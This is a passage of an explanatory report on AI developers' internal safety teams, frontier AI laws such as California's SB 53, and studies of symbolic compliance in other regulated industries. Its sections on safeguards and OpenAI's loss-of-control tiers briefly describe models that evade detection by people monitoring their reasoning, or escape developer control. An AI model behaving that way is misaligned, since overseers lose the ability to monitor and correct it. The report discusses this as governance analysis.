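# How internal safety teams at AI developers relate to outside regulatory oversight

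## Internal safety teams and the laws that now address them

An internal safety team at an AI company tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, designs safeguards and advises on release. This section covers the teams at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are two of the largest. For several years these teams worked under policies that their companies had written and could change at will. Since 1 January 2026, *California SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. European Union rules cover many of the same subjects, and a similar New York law takes effect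 in January 2027.

None of these laws requires a government test before release. Company employees still design and run the tests, and regulators learn the results mostly from what those employees write. It is unclear how much a legal duty can change a company's conduct when its own staff supply nearly all the evidence.

### What a safety team does before a release

The work starts with a threat model, an account of how someone might use an AI model to cause great harm, or how the model might cause it on its own. From this the team derives capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each of three subjects: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. In biology, a model reaches High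 when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can run the whole engineering cycle without a human. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development.

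Testers can't let a novice build a weapon to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, so they use proxies. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, each with a score, fixed in advance, that serves as a warning. If the results leave doubt, the company can add slower work such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model) or laboratory studies. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea for a weapon to the release of the agent, and include questions on how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. To learn what a determined attacker could get from the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software they have. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw ability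 out of a model after its release.

OpenAI then plans safeguards separately for malicious users and for a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. The team can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what people ask of it, or restricting access to customers the company has vetted. It can guard against a misaligned model by limiting what the system can reach and monitoring its actions. The team has to say how it measured each safeguard's effect and what risk remains. It reports its findings to people higher up in the company in two internal documents, a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. The public gets a system card, which describes a model's tests and safeguards at release.

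How these people fit into the company is less settled than the procedure. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to develop threat models, run capability tests and set thresholds within its Safety Systems organisation (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team. OpenAI denied this and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Both accounts describe senior staff in existing teams, each responsible for one subject, but they differ on whether this still counts as a preparedness team. SB 53 would permit either arrangement, because it requires a large developer to describe its internal governance but sets no minimum staff, budget or rank for the people who do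 the testing.

### Who decides

Safety staff at OpenAI send their reports to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders from several departments, as the preparedness team did under the first version of the framework. The group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards too weak and propose other terms. The chief executive or a designee, rather than the safety staff, makes the final decision after receiving the group's recommendation and may accept any remaining risk.

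The framework explicitly limits the group's independence. The company's leadership appoints the members, for one-year terms, and the chair. Leadership can also make decisions without the group, which, in the framework's wording, cannot "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's executives. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. It can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its position. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes Kolter's trial testimony that the committee twice formally requested a delay of models. This evidence comes from the committee's own chair, and the quoted passage does not show what the delays achieved.

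OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that the company had added by late 2026, one before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it is released to the public. The company's conclusions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviewed every covered release, but a blog post is weak evidence that the practice has changed.

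Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, gives one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, much of the role that a committee plays at OpenAI. Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues look for gaps in the report, and outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any development or release plans that depend on it. The board learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to elect part of the board.

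The board and the trust must give their approval when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the dangers other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis from a research institute, describes this as an additional commitment and notes that Risk Reports go further than system cards because they give the company's reasons for proceeding. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with every model, however, so the system card remains the main document for information about a particular release.

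At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises and one executive decides, while at Anthropic the officer responsible for the policy shares the decision. That officer has more formal power than any member of OpenAI's group. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides how to interpret it, and is among those who receive employees' reports of violations. Neither company gives regulators a vote, and SB 53 does not give them one either.

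### From voluntary frameworks to binding law

AI developers' safety frameworks came before the laws. Anthropic (2026) dates the first version of its policy to September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. For the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on how it had kept its voluntary commitments, and listed the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee among its arrangements. No one could fine a company for failing to keep these commitments. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

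The California legislature explained the step by finding that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, added that the law keeps companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models become more capable or competition increases. A developer may still weaken its framework under SB 53, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

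The statute defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that concern safety teams fall on large frontier developers.

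| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the part outside evaluators played | Before or at release |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
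| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days as a rule |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; for large ones the ban extends to statements about compliance with their framework | At all times |

California defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes many common concerns about AI, such as bias and job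 losses.

A large developer that breaks these rules, or departs from its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue line, the maximum for one violation comes to 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for OpenAI or Anthropic it is far less. The penalty clause covers large developers only, so a smaller frontier developer owes a transparency report but faces no fine under that clause for leaving it out. The ban on misleading statements also has an exception for those that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. (Separate provisions protect employees who report dangers or violations.)

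The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. It cuts the incident reporting deadline to 72 hours, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York has already opened the portal where large developers must register, and National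 Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

### One duty, from the statute to the published report

Three provisions of SB 53 together require a large developer to assess catastrophic risk before releasing a model, though no single sentence says so outright. The developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses dangerous abilities and reviews the results when it decides on a release. It must comply with it, and by the day of release it must publish a summary of the assessments it made under the framework. People at the company use their own judgment at five points in this process: writing the standard, measuring, interpreting, deciding and reporting. OpenAI's documents show who makes these judgments at that company.

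Under SB 53, a company first writes a framework covering ten required topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security. The company decides what to say about each. To comply, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), separate from its *Preparedness Framework*. The new framework sorts AI abilities into tiers. Safety staff, security staff, lawyers and executives may all propose changes to it, but the legal department decides which updates are necessary and oversees them. Because the state can fine a company for departing from its own framework, precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. This gives drafters a reason to prefer terms like "may" and "as appropriate", both of which OpenAI's framework uses often.

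A framework can meet a legal outline and still commit a company to very little. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released an example framework that anyone may copy, based mainly on the Code of Practice and partly on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the document reduced risks to acceptable levels, or that it was even state of the art. Voluntary policies have drawn similar criticism, for example in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). SB 53 addresses part of the problem by making the promises in a large developer's California framework binding, but it does not cover promises the company never made.

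The safety team does the measuring. OpenAI's compliance framework provides for automated tests before release, with performance levels, set in advance, that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. The company picks the tests and the levels, and it "may" bring in outside experts. California requires a large developer to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part, but it could truthfully report that they took no part. An Illinois law that starts in 2027 will add independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers.

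The scores are rarely enough on their own, because a good score on a proxy can mean either that the model is dangerous or that the test was easy. OpenAI therefore bases the finding on a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and its internal rules assign that judgment to the Safety Advisory Group. The company reports that, as a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

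OpenAI's Astra model shows how a company can be interpreting a safety standard while still writing it. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* called for a halt to further development of any Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the document before it had such a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the threshold and that it required stronger safeguards. The company deserves credit for making an unwelcome finding public, but it was revising the standard when it already had the model that the standard was meant to govern.

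The chief executive makes the decision, on the group's recommendation. The compliance framework commits OpenAI to hold back a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards reduce the risk, and to explain in writing why it considers the risk acceptable. California's SB 53 now lets the state seek a fine if OpenAI violates that commitment, but gives it no power to stop a release. The law also sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model, so OpenAI determines what is acceptable.

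The company's last step is to publish the results in a system card or similar document. Under SB 53, a system card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information. The law requires summaries of the assessments, so the staff who write the card choose how much of the underlying evidence to show. They may also redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The company posts the report on its website and does not need any official's approval.

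The company sends summaries of risk from internal use and reports of critical safety incidents directly to the California Office of Emergency Services. It writes the summaries itself and makes the initial decision about whether the law requires it to report an incident. An Attorney General who suspects a violation would begin with the framework and the system card, which the company also wrote. The test logs and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning stay inside the company unless an investigation or lawsuit brings them out or an employee discloses them.

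## What studies of other regulated industries say about compliance on paper

Laws like SB 53 resemble older laws in food processing, chemicals and pollution control that require firms to study their own hazards and write a plan, but leave the choice of controls to the firms. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) named this approach and distinguished it from two more familiar kinds of rule. A technology-based rule prescribes equipment or a procedure, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on what comes out of the chimney, and lets the firm decide how to reach it. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to look for hazards, decide what to do about them and usually document both.

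Legislators turn to management-based rules when prescribing technology and setting a required result both work badly. Prescribing technology makes sense if firms resemble each other and their methods stay the same for years. Setting a result makes sense if officials can measure it cheaply. Food processing meets neither condition. Inspectors can't see or smell microbes, and laboratory results may arrive after perishable food has left the plant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) remarked that even among juice makers, no two had the same ingredients, technique or building. The firm knows best where its own process might go wrong, so the law requires the firm to identify the hazards itself. Frontier AI is similar, since developers change their methods quickly and no official can directly measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon.

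Relying on the firm's better knowledge also has a weakness. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors would never have found, especially if the hazard is expensive to fix. The law depends most on the firm's expertise for such hazards, which are also the ones the firm can most easily keep quiet about.

### Food plants with poor plans and better results

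The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued a planning rule for meat and poultry in 1996, and the FDA has a similar one for seafood. Under both, a processor lists what could contaminate the food at each stage of production. It then picks the steps where it can remove or reduce each hazard, such as cooking, and sets a limit for each step, such as a minimum temperature. It also writes down how it will check the limits and what it will do if it breaches one. The agencies offer examples of hazards and responses, but the firm chooses its own limits.

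Neither the FDA nor the USDA approves plans in advance, so a lot depends on later inspection. In the first years, the FDA visited each fish processor only once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspectors read the firm's records instead. The USDA had staff in meat plants continuously, but they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review every plan in their areas. When the USDA examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis.

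Yet the food seems to have become safer. USDA sampling found that Salmonella in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent after the rule took effect, depending on the product. Illnesses from the seven main food bacteria that federal health officials track fell by 23 percent between 1996 and 2001. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures do not control for anything else that changed in those years. Still, the figures give some reason to doubt that the quality of the paperwork a law produces shows how well the law works. Perhaps having to look for hazards changed what plant managers noticed, even when they wrote up the results badly. By the same reasoning, how detailed an AI developer's safety framework is would be only weak evidence of how well the developer behaves.

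Such laws also vary in strictness. Massachusetts required firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but did not require them to carry out their plans and kept the plans confidential. California's SB 53 is stricter on both points, because a large developer must publish its framework and comply with it. But California does not require advance approval of the frameworks, whereas Canada approves fish processors' plans before the firms may use them. Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement by the regulator helps most when nobody can say beforehand what makes a plan acceptable. That is largely true of AI safety frameworks. Early involvement also takes more of the regulator's resources and requires staff who can tell a good plan from a bad one.

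### Why organisations keep policies they do not use

Symbolic compliance means creating policies and offices that show attention to a law without changing the conduct the law targets. It need not involve lying. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic explanation, which distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes) from the work people do each day. Organisations adopt much of the formal structure because outsiders expect it. A safety department makes a company look responsible, which brings it customers, money and tolerance from the state, whether or not the department prevents accidents.

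A formal policy can get in the way of the work. Enforcing it strictly would slow production or expose how often people depart from it, but dropping it would damage the organisation's reputation. Many organisations therefore keep the policy without making the work follow it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and don't look closely. They state goals so vaguely that nobody can fail to meet them, and inspections become ceremonial. Organisations also give little attention to data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals count patients treated and avoid information on cure rates, while schools play down measures of achievement. Most of the people involved act in good faith and assume that everyone else does too. Outsiders often accept the arrangement because a real inspection might force them to act on what they found.

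Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not measure how common decoupling is. Their theory predicts decoupling where outsiders find an organisation's output hard to judge. Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based regulation under largely the same conditions. Governments therefore tend to use this approach where firms can most easily satisfy it on paper, and a legislature that adopts it has to plan for that.

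### How firms' policies became evidence in court

A firm's symbolic policies can fool outsiders, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that they can also change what the law means. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the content of the law then comes partly from the organisations it regulates. The main evidence is from American employment law.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but neither it nor the related statutes told employers which internal arrangements would satisfy the ban. Employers responded by creating structures that a judge or a journalist could see, such as equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies. Lawyers and personnel managers then told employers that these structures would protect them in court. They also restated the law's aims in the language of management, so that a complaint about racism might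 become a personality conflict. Employees absorbed the same ideas, and some did not sue because their employer had a policy. As the structures became common, judges began to treat them as signs of a fair employer. *When organizations rule*, by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, describes how such structures came to stand for compliance first inside organisations and then in the courts.

In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) examined whether judges' deference to employers' compliance structures affected who won. They drew a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read each opinion and recorded how the judge treated 45 types of structure. They coded a judge as deferring when the judge used a structure as evidence against discrimination without examining whether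 it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Even a minimal examination counted as scrutiny, so the study probably understates how often judges deferred.

*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) is an example of a court deferring to a company's policy. An employee claimed that a supervisor had harassed her, and the company pointed to its complaint procedure. Under that procedure, she was supposed to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and the company did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these problems but still ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), by contrast, the judge checked how the employer had used its policy. The company had refused a woman a promotion, citing its rule against employing relatives. The judge found that it had often ignored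 the rule for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for the employee.

Deference grew over time. In the district courts, where cases begin, judges deferred in 20 to 30 percent of their opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from nothing before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the sampled opinions. With other features of the case held constant, each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, nearly as much as a structure that the judge had examined and found adequate.

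Judges may decide for the employer first and mention its policies afterwards, and Krieger and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out from written opinions. They offer some evidence that this is not the full explanation. The association held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more. It also held in a group of cases where the law forbids judges to draw inferences in the employer's favour. The coders recorded whether a judge had looked at a structure but did not check whether it worked, so some of the employers who benefited from deference may have had good policies.

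*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's 2016 book on the theory, examines when symbolic structures might still be effective. Court opinions are poor evidence on this question because they show who won rather than what happened in the workplace.

### Studies that measured results

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) examined whether planning mandates reduce pollution. Fourteen American states adopted such mandates for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. The study followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, comparing those in the fourteen states with those elsewhere. Plants under a mandate reduced their total toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

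This result is stronger evidence than the claims of individual states because it rests on a comparison group. Massachusetts, for example, reported that its firms cut their use of toxic chemicals by 41 percent and their emissions by 87 percent between 1990 and 1999. But many of its New England neighbours, including states without a comparable law, also did better than the national average.

Bennear's figures on releases come from a federal inventory to which plants report their own releases, a weakness that matters for AI. Another study of pollution plans, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A firm that expects checks may pollute less, or it may just report more honestly. Coglianese and Nash, who consider the wider field in *Management-Based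 Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think such strategies can produce positive results, but that these are too small or unreliable for the strategies to be the mainstay of environmental protection.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied when firms keep their promises to police themselves. Their 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to firms that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations, and some facilities committed to doing so. They were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through.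 Because facilities chose whether to take part, those that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data miss. Heavy surveillance also affects how many violations come to light. Even so, the finding about surveillance casts doubt on the hope that self-regulation can replace inspectors, and SB 53 does not provide for inspectors at AI companies.

What a firm sets up internally also matters. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (*Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, 2006) combined federal workforce data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of when each had adopted any of seven diversity programmes. They then checked whether the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management rose after adoption.

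The programmes that put a person or group in charge (affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff) did best, and significant increases followed them. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. No increase followed diversity training or grading managers on diversity, although both worked better in firms that had also made someone responsible. Several programmes had stronger effects in firms under federal affirmative action rules, which typically led the employer to assign a manager to compliance. Outside pressure and internal authority seem to have reinforced each other.

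This study was observational. Employers chose their own programmes, and those that appointed a diversity manager may have cared more about diversity to begin with. The federal data also put everyone above first-line supervisor into one category, so Kalev and colleagues could not tell whether anyone reached the executive ranks. Later research supports at least the findings on training. Kalev and Dobbin (2024) report small or no effects, even in programmes that psychologists had designed and delivered with care. In one large field experiment, training reduced measured bias in some groups without necessarily reducing discrimination.

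These results suggest asking whether anyone at an AI developer has both responsibility for safety and the power to act on it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who shares release decisions with the chief executive. That looks more like the arrangements that worked than a training course or published principles do. But the resemblance is only structural, and the evidence comes from a very different kind of work.

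### Boeing's own employees as the regulator's eyes

An employee can have formal authority and still be unable to use it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, has long allowed manufacturers' staff to do part of its certification work. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, employees known as authorised representatives checked designs against federal rules on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected these employees, paid their salaries, and managed their work and careers.

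The 737 MAX had new flight-control software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor data triggered the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated and published their findings in September 2020. They described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew of the result, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

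The committee's report also made public a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016, during certification of the MAX, of its representatives who acted for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and does not establish that pressure caused the failure to tell the FAA about the simulator result. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the structure of Boeing's programme did not ensure that these staff were independent enough.

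The House investigators also described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts after Boeing objected. Hiring more government staff would not by itself have fixed that. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf, and makes it illegal for a manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with their work. The law leaves much of the checking with the manufacturers, but the employees who do it answer to the FAA as well as to their employer.

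### The case for broad mandates

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful conclusion about vague laws. For *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), they interviewed corporate privacy officers in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain. They found that officers in the United States and Germany had the most influence inside their companies. In France and Spain, where detailed rules required many filings, privacy work tended to be narrower and more administrative.

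Their explanation for the American case is uncertainty. The Federal Trade Commission can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices, which it has defined case by case. State laws also made companies tell customers when their data had leaked, so privacy failures brought bad publicity. Executives could not meet these demands by completing a form. They needed someone who could predict what the regulator and the public would object to next, and that person gained a budget, access to senior management and a say in new products.

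Edelman, like Bamberger and Mulligan, describes professionals who work out what a vague law means in practice. In Edelman's account, they serve management and interpret the law in a way that protects it. Bamberger and Mulligan describe professionals who use the law's vagueness to win arguments inside the firm. The difference may be due to outside pressure. American privacy officers could point to an active regulator and to leaks that customers would hear about, whereas many employers in Edelman's cases faced judges who didn't check whether the policy matched practice.

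The evidence for the hopeful view is weaker than the evidence for Edelman's. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field, who had reason to describe their work as important. The interviews also could not show whether customers' data were safer. Ari Waldman, a legal scholar who interviewed engineers and lawyers at technology companies for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), found that the privacy officers' ideas often failed to reach the people who built the products. Still, Bamberger and Mulligan identify a drawback of precise rules. If California specified every test that an AI developer must run, safety staff might spend their time on those tests and lose the standing to raise a danger that the state had not anticipated.

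### What to look for, and where AI differs

These studies suggest some things that an outsider can look for when a company claims to comply.

| What to look at | Suggests symbolic compliance | Suggests substantive compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | The company does what it had already planned to do | A finding delays, changes or stops a plan, and a record shows it |
| Authority | Specialists advise, and executives can ignore them without giving reasons | A named person can block a decision or send it to the board |
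| Evidence | Counts of tests run, staff trained and policies issued | Results that outsiders can compare over time, including bad ones |
| Hazards in the plan | Only those that outsiders already know about | Some that only the company could have found |
| Outside review | Someone checks that the plan exists and that staff follow it | Someone also checks whether the plan would work |
| Position of the checkers | The managers whose deadlines are at stake control their careers | They can go to the regulator directly, and the law protects them |

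A changed decision is the most telling of these signs and the hardest to establish, because an outsider has to know what the company would have done without the law. Comparing documents is easier. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a framework for complying with the law and a separate internal policy, so a reader can at least see which promises appear in only one of them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that auditors whom a firm chooses and pays have a reason to go easy on it, and proposals for AI audits must address the same problem.

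The comparison with AI is weak in several ways. Inspectors can count Salmonella in meat plants every year and see when a plant falls behind. SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes that may happen once or never, so a study of AI safety like Bennear's would have no series of harms to measure and would have to rely on proxies such as test results and near misses. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, whereas the federal rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 facilities. A regulator could therefore read every developer's framework closely, which the USDA could not do for its meat plants, but researchers will never have thousands of firms to compare.

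Edelman's evidence also applies only partly to AI developers. American employment statutes did not require any particular structure, so an employer's policy was at most indirect evidence that it had obeyed the law. SB 53 does require a framework, so a developer that publishes one has met part of the law whether or not it improves safety. Employees could also sue over discrimination, which gave researchers thousands of published opinions to study, but only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. If officials there come to accept a well-presented framework as proof of careful conduct, they will not bring a case, and researchers will have no opinion to study.

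Boeing's representatives exercised government authority over an aircraft that could not carry passengers without the FAA's certificate, and the FAA grounded the fleet after the second crash. An AI developer's safety staff have no such authority, and SB 53 gives California no power to withdraw a model from use, which makes Boeing's example more worrying for AI companies.

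## Separate documents for the law and for internal policy: Anthropic and OpenAI

SB 53 makes a large developer's safety framework binding, but the developer decides which document counts as the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a well-known safety policy before the law existed. Both have kept that policy as company policy and written a separate document to meet their legal duties. California can fine a company for departing from the separate document, but generally not for departing from the original policy.

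### How each company came to have two documents

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as one of the practices the bill would formalise. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of using that policy as the framework the law requires. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that no other major AI company had yet set out how it would comply. Anthropic said the new document would cover its duties under SB 53 and other laws. The Responsible Scaling Policy would stay voluntary and describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law, wording that also allows the policy to be less strict than the law.

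In its voluntary policy, Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping the documents separate. First, some terms have different meanings in the policy and the statute. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems, a much higher bar than the one in SB 53. Second, the company wants the policy to focus on the risks it considers most important, and expects the policy would lose that focus if it grew with every new law.

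OpenAI took longer, publishing its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and about two months before the European Commission could impose fines. In the document, OpenAI designates it as its framework under the California law. In Europe, it also serves as the public summary of OpenAI's Safety and Security Framework, a fuller plan that companies following the Code of Practice give to the EU's AI Office. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

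OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly which document was its SB 53 framework between January and May, but it was most likely the Preparedness Framework. In February, OpenAI rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex against that framework's thresholds in the model's system card. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused the company of breaking the framework and therefore the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI rejected the group's reading of the wording and was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nolan's account does not suggest that OpenAI pointed to a different document as the binding one, although that would have been an easy defence if it were true.

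### Which risks the documents cover

Both compliance frameworks cover some kinds of risk that the companies' own policies leave out. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the three subjects of its Preparedness Framework and adds radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and the wider problem of losing control of a model. Some of these additions have few safeguards behind them. OpenAI still builds its weapons safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, arguing that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting.

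Where OpenAI's two documents overlap, their thresholds are very similar. In biology, Tier 2 of the new framework matches the High level of the old one, and Tier 3 matches Critical. In cybersecurity, a Tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that stop small organisations from attacking at scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

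The tiers for loss of control are based on both skill and deception. A Tier 2 model handles long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the risks related to self-improvement.

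OpenAI has no worked-out tiers for harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion. The company says that its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on what many accounts do over weeks and may not show up in a test of single answers. But monitoring after release comes too late to give the company a reason to hold a model back.

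Manipulation probably appears in OpenAI's framework because the EU's Code of Practice names it as a risk that companies must assess, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. Marchetti (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*, reports that critics complained OpenAI had earlier dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework. If so, European rules led OpenAI to address a risk it had removed from its own policy, although without setting a level of danger at which it must act.

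Anthropic's documents differ in a similar way. In version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic sets four thresholds:

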